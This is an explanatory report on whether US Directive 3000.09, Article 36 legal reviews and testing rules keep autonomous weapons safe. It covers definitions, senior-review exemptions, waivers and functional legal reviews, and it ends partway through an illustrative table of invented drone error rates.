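# Do policy directives, legal reviews and testing rules keep autonomous weapons safe?

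## What rules are meant to keep autonomous weapons safe, and what would it mean for them to work?

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some have been in service for decades, and armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to many more. Governments try to keep these weapons safe in four ways: policy directives that set out who must approve a weapon and on what conditions, legal reviews of new weapons, testing before troops receive them, and rules that require human judgement over the use of force.

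The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomous weapons. Its Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for designing, approving, testing and using autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The definitions below follow the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

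### Who picks the target

The most familiar autonomous weapon is probably the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars. According to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS), the Harpy in autonomous mode circles over a region for up to nine hours and compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radar signals. When it finds a match, it homes in on the radar and attacks without anyone approving that particular target.

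A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the "fire and forget" missile as an example. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, fires and turns away, and the missile steers itself to that aircraft. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find candidate targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person selects what it attacks.

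An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Missile-defence systems that guard ships and bases can work this way. Missiles may arrive too fast, or in too large a number at once, for a person to approve each shot, so the system fires by itself while the operator stands ready to stop it.

These definitions make no mention of AI, and the Harpy manages without machine learning. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the standard definition takes in anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, all of them old technology. (The US directive then excludes mines from its scope by name.)

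Hardware alone also doesn't determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. On that account, the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of settings or orders could make it autonomous.

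Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Analysts still disagree about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 UN report connected to attacks in Libya carried out without a data link to the operator. Its manufacturer disputes that it was fully autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U drone autonomous in 2025, and Just Security treats it as a working example of an autonomous weapon. CSIS, however, judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest.

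The phrase "target groups" is also ambiguous. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not "any tank of this model." Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Just Security raises this case and finds no clear answer on whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. If they may, selecting the formation as a target comes close to ordering the drones to search for tanks.

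A UN expert group has worked for years on its own definition. Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a human has set the target's parameters. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed definition, which resembles the American one but adds that the attack results in loss of life. They still find it too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy objects can kill people with falling debris.

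### What "safe" means

According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. These are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The directive's glossary also includes in the term any collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

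Safety in this sense depends on how often wrong attacks happen and how much damage each one does. If a hypothetical fleet of drones makes 2,000 attacks in a year, one in 200 goes wrong, and each wrong attack kills three people on average, the fleet kills 30 people by mistake. Better target recognition might halve the number of wrong attacks, or a smaller warhead might halve the deaths per wrong attack, and either change would reduce the total to 15.

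Any weapon can fail, and the department does not require one that never does. In its glossary, it defines "minimizing" as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires. The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

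Safety and lawfulness are different. A commander who deliberately aims an accurate missile at civilians commits a crime, but the missile hits what he meant it to hit, so there is no unintended engagement. If a drone attacks its own side's trucks because it mistakes them for the enemy's, that is a serious safety failure, but its users may have broken no law. In a letter about the coming update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent this kind of friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, in the hope that a host country would restrict American bases or overflights.

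Safety is also distinct from military effectiveness. A drone that misses everything and crashes in an empty field is safe but useless, and one that destroys nine enemy launchers may be very effective even if it also destroys an ambulance. Counting unintended engagements leaves out the deaths that occur when a defensive weapon holds its fire. If a missile-defence system fails to shoot and the incoming missile kills 20 soldiers, those deaths are not counted. Judging a safety rule by that count alone could therefore miss some of the harm the rule causes.

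### One weapon from concept to use

The US Army might want a small drone to find and destroy mobile rocket launchers far behind the front, where enemy jamming would cut the radio link. No operator could choose each launcher, so the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

The drone begins as a written concept, which says that it will search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for up to an hour, attack launchers and leave everything else alone. Human judgement is already a design requirement at this stage. The commander must be able to set the area and the time limit, and a drone that cannot finish an attack within them must break it off or get further input from an operator.

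Under the policy directive, three top Pentagon officials conduct the first senior review before formal development begins. They look at the design, the risk to people and objects other than the target, and the plans for testing. Lawyers also complete a preliminary legal review by then.

Engineers then build the drone and check it in two ways. Verification means checking that they built it to its specification, for instance that it recognises launchers in 95 per cent of test images. Validation means checking that the specification fits the real task. If all the test images show launchers in open fields, but real crews park under trees, the drone can pass verification and fail validation. Later, in operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone under conditions meant to resemble combat, with jamming and decoys.

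Before the Army fields the drone, meaning issues it to units for use, lawyers finish the full legal review, which examines whether soldiers can use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct such a review. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires one. Senior officials then review the drone a second time, and if they approve, the Army can field it.

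Once a unit has the drone, its commander must judge whether, where and when to use it, and with what knowledge of civilians and friendly troops nearby. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Other governments word the rule differently. The United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

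After fielding the drone, the Army must still monitor it, test changes to its software, and go back to the senior officials if it substantially alters the targets, the setting or the algorithms. Even so, most of the safeguards apply mainly at earlier stages. In a note that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for an expert meeting in March 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how humans and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. The safeguards also depend on one another. The lawyer who must judge whether the drone can tell a launcher from a lorry and the officer who writes the training manual both rely heavily on the test results, so a misleading test can undermine all the later steps.

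### Coverage, compliance and effect

A rule makes a weapon safer only if it applies to that weapon (coverage), people follow it (compliance), and following it reduces harm (effect).

Suppose an army's drones make six wrong attacks in every thousand missions. The army orders that every autonomous drone must carry an electronic boundary and must not fire outside it. The order applies to every model in service, and inspectors find a working boundary in each drone. A year later, the rate of wrong attacks is unchanged. The rule had full coverage and compliance but no effect, because the drones were mistaking farm tractors inside the boundary for rocket launchers.

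A rule's overall effect is the product of the three parts. If a rule covers weapons that account for 80 per cent of the wrong attacks, if units follow it in 75 per cent of those cases, and if following it halves the number of wrong attacks, the total falls by 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. If any part is zero, the rule has no effect. The first figure has to be a share of the risk rather than of the weapons, because an army could cover nine models out of ten and exempt the one that causes most of the wrong attacks.

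Each part can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. On coverage, CSIS argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, while software that assigns targets to many drones at once may soon select the targets. If officials don't treat that software as a weapon, the directive's safeguards won't cover the system that chooses the targets.

To comply with a rule, people have to know what it requires. Allen's CSIS commentary quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy obliged him to keep a human in every decision to fire. The policy contained no such obligation, and it exempted some of the defensive uses he had in mind even from senior review. He erred on the side of caution, but officers can presumably also overlook restrictions that do exist.

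A rule's effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The government has an interest in keeping the technology available, and its argument does not show that any given weapon achieves this. But if some weapon does, a rule that keeps it out of service could leave soldiers using a less accurate one and killing more people by mistake.

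### Two reasons for doubt

The first reason to doubt the safeguards is that some of these systems may be too complex to predict. A weapon's behaviour depends on combinations of conditions such as light, weather, damage, software version and the presence of other machines. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off make 1,048,576 combinations, and a thousand trials, each testing a different one, would cover less than 0.1 per cent of them. Testers have to assume that the weapon will behave much the same in the combinations they haven't tested. That assumption is often reasonable for a simple mechanism, but much less so for software that has learned to recognise targets from examples. Lundgren and Wood consider the extreme case of a weapon that keeps learning during use, and conclude that it almost certainly could not undergo the testing required for fielding.

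People who build AI share some of this doubt. During a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which quotes him, adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. His judgement is informed, but it concerns one kind of software and has little bearing on a weapon like the Harpy.

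The second reason, which also applies to simple weapons, is that battlefields differ from test ranges. The directive lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the department carried this list over from the 2012 version, so it has known of the problem since at least then. The rules require tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. But testers can stage only the countermeasures they have thought of, and a real enemy keeps inventing new ones after the tests are over. If that enemy put a radar of a type in the Harpy's library on a hospital roof, the drone could work exactly as it had on the range and still hit the hospital.

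## What does the US directive require, and which weapons escape its senior review?

Directive 3000.09 sets design and testing duties for almost every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in the US armed forces. Some autonomous weapons must also go through the two-stage senior review. Weapons that escape the review must still meet the design and testing duties. As far as is publicly known, the January 2023 version remains in force. President Trump ordered an update, which was due by early September 2026 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text had appeared publicly by early December.

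Neither level covers cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that this leaves out police, border forces, and the CIA, which has made wide use of armed drones.

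### Duties for every weapon in scope

A weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also keep its attacks within the intended limits on time, area and other conditions. If it can't, it must break off or consult an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time limit. Under that wording, the launcher-hunting drone could have followed a lorry 30 kilometres out of its search area, as long as its hour was not up. Human Rights Watch, which criticises much of the 2023 revision, welcomes the limit on area.

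These limits apply to the weapon but don't give anyone a way to call it back. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, imagines an air-to-air missile that looks for its target with computer vision and that nobody can overrule after launch. He presents this missile as consistent with the directive. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let a person stop an attack. However, the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. It is unclear how that applies to a missile already in the air.

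Engineers must protect weapons against tampering and cyberattack, and the strength of the protection should match the damage that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. Controls must show trained operators the system's status, which actions they must take and which the system will take, and must offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The testing duties apply no matter how the department buys the weapon. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, check that any AI is robust, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the first round of operational testing, they must test further changes to make sure critical safety features still work. The 2012 version required tests of every new "operating state" (roughly, a condition the system can be in). In the 2023 version, the director of operational testing decides when such tests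 are necessary.

Human Rights Watch also sees a weakening in the wording. The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" good performance, while the 2023 version requires them only to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure" in its opening sentence, and no amount of testing could ensure how a weapon behaves in battle.

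The revision also removed the phrase "loss of control". A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgement. The 2023 version keeps much of the substance. It refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with the system, which includes hijacking, and its general duty to minimise failures covers weapons that operators can't control for other reasons.

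Another objection concerns the revised definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this change excludes harm to civilians near a correctly chosen target. The official replied that the department meant to broaden the term. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, which addresses most of this concern.

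### How the senior review works

The military service, or other part of the department, that wants the weapon starts the review. It must send any weapon that needs approval to the under secretary for policy, so in practice it is the first to judge whether approval is needed. A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 version of the directive created. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and the Joint Staff. The group also supports the senior officials during a review, and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explains that its purpose is partly to get them the evidence they need. The group's role is only advisory, and it considers whether a weapon needs review only when a service asks.

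Research, prototypes and experiments need no approval, as Horowitz stresses. Formal development starts at the Milestone B decision point for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. Using a prototype operationally also counts as fielding, so the Army couldn't avoid the review by sending one into combat.

The two rounds involve different officials and different findings:

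| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, tactics and training let them exercise it |
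| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
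| Training and controls | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

Officials must make the findings on time and area and on risk to non-targets only in the earlier round of review, when there is a design but no finished weapon. The general duty to stay within limits still applies later, and the tests before fielding must be proportionate to the harm an unintended engagement could cause. But officials don't have to find specifically that the finished weapon is as safe for non-targets as its designers predicted.

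All three officials in a round must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. They may approve any type of weapon, including one that targets people. The 2012 version was neither a moratorium nor a de facto barrier, though Kahn recalls that Human Rights Watch once called it a moratorium and some leaders inside the department treated its review as a barrier. The Pentagon does not comment on reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

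Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist based on existing rules. If he is right, an exempt weapon faces much the same standards as a reviewed one, but it is not scrutinized by senior officials outside the military service that wants it.

An approval also covers later variants, unless their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, a word the directive does not define. The 2023 version states explicitly that a weapon needs review if a modification makes it autonomous, even if, as Kahn notes, it has been in service for years. Human Rights Watch thinks the new rules on modifications may address a complaint that the first armed drones escaped proper review because the military originally deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

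### Exemptions and the waiver

The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones.
- Operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of bases with people in them, or of ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
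- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by selecting only materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The revision added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the 2012 version lacked. It also extended the exemption for bases and crewed platforms to "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be located away from what it protects. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on development.

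The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms, because it does not mention local defence or fast or massed attacks. Read literally, it could let an uncrewed patrol boat carry a gun that selects and fires on a single slow motorboat, without senior review, as long as an operator supervises the gun. The motorboat counts as equipment even with four people in it. The 2012 version barred exempt defensive weapons from "selecting humans as targets", and the current limit to materiel has much the same effect. Neither wording protects the crew of a boat or aircraft that the weapon selects.

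The 2023 revision dropped one safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required those on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. A drone meant to switch to autonomous attack when the link fails would still need review, because it has an autonomous mode. But only the directive's general duties on failures now cover an accidental switch.

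Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt. Combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, need the senior officials' approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

A weapon that does need review can avoid it through a waiver. "In cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements. The directive neither defines urgent need nor sets a date on which a waiver expires. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 version omits that exception. Lawyers must still review the weapon, because a separate passage requires the services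 to arrange this, and the waiver covers neither that passage nor the testing duties. It does remove the senior officials' duty to check that the services have done both. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department has had to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Three weapons in the flowchart

A flowchart in the directive summarizes which weapons are exempt from senior review. A weapon is exempt if an earlier approval covers it or if it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. An operator-supervised system is exempt if it attacks equipment to defend crewed platforms, occupied bases, or uncrewed vehicles or vessels. A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is also exempt. All other weapons go to the senior officials for review.

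The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track. Horowitz writes that it has protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks by equipment such as missiles, so it is exempt from senior review. An automatic gun guarding an occupied base is also exempt, unless it is also meant to target people, such as soldiers climbing the fence.

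The exemption assumes that an operator can step in before the gun does unacceptable damage. When missiles arrive seconds apart, the operator may have no time to notice a mistake. The gun still meets the definition if its designers provided a way to step in, even if operators rarely manage to use it.

A fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen aircraft is exempt from senior review because the directive counts it as semi-autonomous. The exemption is less certain for missiles that lock on after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, once it switches on, will find only the chosen targets. A missile fired at a lone warship on the open ocean easily meets this condition. If a crew fires the same missile into a strait full of tankers, the claim that a person selected the target is much weaker.

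Horowitz's hypothetical computer-vision missile raises the same difficulty. He argues that it differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker. That is true if the pilot has chosen a particular flight of enemy aircraft. But if the pilot has released the missile to find any enemy aircraft, it selects its target from a general class, which is not a "specific target group" under the directive, so the missile would need review.

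Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. According to Ukrainian intelligence, as reported by Just Security, Russia deployed the drone in February 2025, and it can operate where jamming blocks radio control and reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets by itself. The directive doesn't bind Russia, but an American drone matching that description would need both rounds of approval, or a waiver, because it is not limited to targets an operator has chosen, does not defend anything, has no human supervisor, and kills.

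It is unclear whether the Russian drone chooses its own targets. If operators choose a particular convoy before launch and the software only finds that convoy again, an American copy would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how similar semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. The drones could find and rank targets and keep flying after losing their signal, but Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens.

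The rules are unclear about whether Anduril's Altius needs senior review. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator reportedly decides whether to attack. The directive requires review for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes", which seems to include the Altius. The flowchart, however, exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. A service could reasonably follow either wording.

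### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive deliberately does not define the human judgement that every weapon it covers must allow. The US government wrote in an August 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and that the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within a single weapon.

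Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that a person makes an informed decision before the use of force and is responsible for it. With the Phalanx, commanders authorise the ship's defence and a sailor switches on the automatic mode. He also imagines a future uncrewed aircraft sent to destroy enemy bombers. The commander who authorises the mission never sees the individual bombers but is responsible for what the aircraft does.

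The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the omission was intentional. He thinks the phrase suggests that a person watches and approves throughout an attack, which is not true even of many ordinary guided missiles. The US government has long opposed "meaningful human control" for the same reason. It makes an exception for nuclear weapons, promising in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on their use.

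Horowitz's reading makes the rule workable but also easy to satisfy, because somebody orders almost every attack. Any force the rule has must come from requiring an informed decision, by a commander who can set the limits, understands what the weapon tends to get wrong and has usable controls. A drone whose commander could not foresee its behaviour ought to fail that requirement. Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. The three officials decide for a weapon under senior review, but for an exempt weapon the decision seems to rest largely with the service buying it.

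In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A year earlier, Horowitz had explained such statements by saying that senior leaders sometimes misstate policy and that "the loop" has two meanings. It can refer to a whole operation, where a person always approves the mission and sends the forces, or to a single shot, where nobody has to approve the target and, with an autonomous weapon, by definition nobody does. The official's statement is defensible in the first sense, but members of the public will probably understand it in the second and believe in a safeguard that the directive doesn't contain.

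### What counts as selecting a target

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on who selects the target, but the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive define selection differently. The 2012 version defines it as "the determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which is a decision. The 2023 version defines it as "the identification" of a target "for engagement", which could also mean recognizing a target.

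Suppose a program scans drone video, marks 50 vehicles as rocket launchers and shows them to an officer, who approves each one with a click. Under the 2012 wording, the officer selects the targets because she decides which ones to engage. One could argue that under the 2023 wording the program selects them, because it has already identified them for engagement. The rest of the glossary weakens that argument, since a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential targets" if an operator keeps control of the decision to select. The officer probably still counts as the one who selects, but the glossary now describes the machine's task and the human's in nearly the same words.

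In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) compares the US definition with others, including one by the chair of the UN expert group, which covers weapons able to "identify, select, and engage" a target. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) shows that this wording was still in the chair's June 2026 draft. The draft seems to treat identifying and selecting as separate steps, whereas the Pentagon defines selecting as a kind of identifying. Two governments could therefore accept the same wording and still disagree about which of their weapons it covers.

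Just Security argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon should tighten its definitions rather than replace them. It said the department should state how narrow a "specific target group" must be, and warned that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. It also raised the question of where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit.

Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. If a program proposes a target and an officer approves it, the missile that strikes it is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. The program itself may fall into the gap that CSIS identified, where even the directive's testing requirements don't apply.

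## What can a legal review establish about an autonomous weapon?

A legal review establishes whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, and under what conditions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, but that doesn't make rifles unlawful. Poison is unlawful in any use. Many weapons fall between these two cases. A heavy rocket may be lawful against a tank column in the desert but unlawful against one army lorry in a crowded market, so a reviewer would approve it with restrictions.

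Article 36 also covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare, which may include software that proposes targets, a category the US directive seems not to cover. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) considers Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets for analysts to check. He classes it as a means of warfare because it directly affects a force's ability to attack, even though people make the final decision.

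### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but both review their weapons. The United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Israel praises legal reviews but does not accept that every state must carry them out.

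The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. Buchan agrees in part. He thinks the Conventions require a review before a state fields a weapon, but not at the earlier stages that Article 36 covers, and that this review must cover only the law of war, not all international law. If he is right, the United States is legally required to do part of the review it now does voluntarily.

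American policy also covers less, because it requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means and methods in general. A sensor that guides a missile to its target is part of the weapon system. Buchan also counts all of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a weapon system, because an unbroken chain links the detection of a rocket to its interception. A program like Lavender passes names to officers who then decide whether and how to attack, so it fits that description poorly. American lawyers might therefore not have to review it.

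### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, and states organise their reviews differently. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*. Sweden has used a government-appointed committee. The best-known method comes from the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), which brought together the practice of the few states that had disclosed theirs.

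The reviewer first considers what the weapon is meant to attack, how it destroys or injures, and how troops will use it. The reviewer then examines technical data, including the targeting mechanism's accuracy, reliability and failure rate, the area the weapon affects, and whether users can confine its effects in time and space. Doctors and environmental experts may also contribute. Lawand recommends giving reviewers the power to order tests, and cites a US Army regulation that already required developers to run experiments when the army's top lawyer asked for them.

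A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. Its treaty obligations may differ from the seller's, and it may plan to use the weapon differently.

Next, the reviewer checks whether a specific ban applies. Treaties and customary law prohibit several kinds of weapons, including chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, so an autonomous drone with an ordinary explosive warhead passes this step.

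If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. It also must not be indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. This rule matters most for autonomous weapons, because poor target recognition can make a weapon indiscriminate even if its warhead is small and precise.

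None of these rules is meant to protect the reviewing state's own troops, so a lawyer has little ground for rejecting a drone prone to friendly fire unless the fault also endangers civilians.

The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for design changes or approve it with conditions. Any conditions should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, so they reach the people who use the weapon. Lawand argues that a state can hardly justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding, because the finding concerns its legal obligations.

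### When software picks the target

In an ordinary legal review, a lawyer only has to establish that a weapon can be used lawfully, which leaves much of the law for the user to apply. Before firing a shell, for example, an officer must apply three rules. Distinction requires attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires taking all feasible steps to reduce that harm.

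With an autonomous weapon, the software does some of that work. The commander of a drone that hunts launchers does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where. If the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, no soldier corrects the mistake. The lawyer therefore has to know how often the software makes this mistake, and in what conditions.

Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force proposes an additional "functional review" for this purpose in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The reviewer lists the targeting tasks the software performs, identifies the legal rule for each, and decides what standard of performance the rule requires. Testers then run the weapon through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer uses the results to assess the legal risk in each setting, decide how much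 human control the weapon needs, and confirm who is responsible for its use.

Australia added this step to its review guide, and Copeland wrote in March 2024 that Australia would try it out over the next 12 to 24 months. States that want to do the same can draw on the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The compendium catalogues realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons.

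Tests can establish more about distinction than about proportionality. A rocket launcher has a recognisable shape, and testers can count how often the software confuses it with something else. People are harder to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected within seconds and may look much the same to a sensor. Proportionality has no fixed answer to test against. Destroying a launcher beside an occupied farmhouse might be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but unlawful if its crew has abandoned it.

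The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that humans must make these judgements. Since the commander can't make them at the moment of the strike, he must consider in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active. He can do that only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. In practice, a lawyer who cannot test whether the software weighs civilian harm correctly can restrict the weapon to places with few or no civilians.

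### An approval for one area and one kind of target

Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and chooses its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the rule of distinction.

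The launcher-hunting drone shows how such conditions could follow from test data. Suppose the army wants to use it both in a desert and in farmland, and that it flies for an hour without meeting any real launchers. The figures are invented:

| | Desert | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles it passes in the hour | 2 | 60 |
| Chance of mistaking each one for a launcher | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
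| Chance of at least one mistake in the hour | 1% | 70% |

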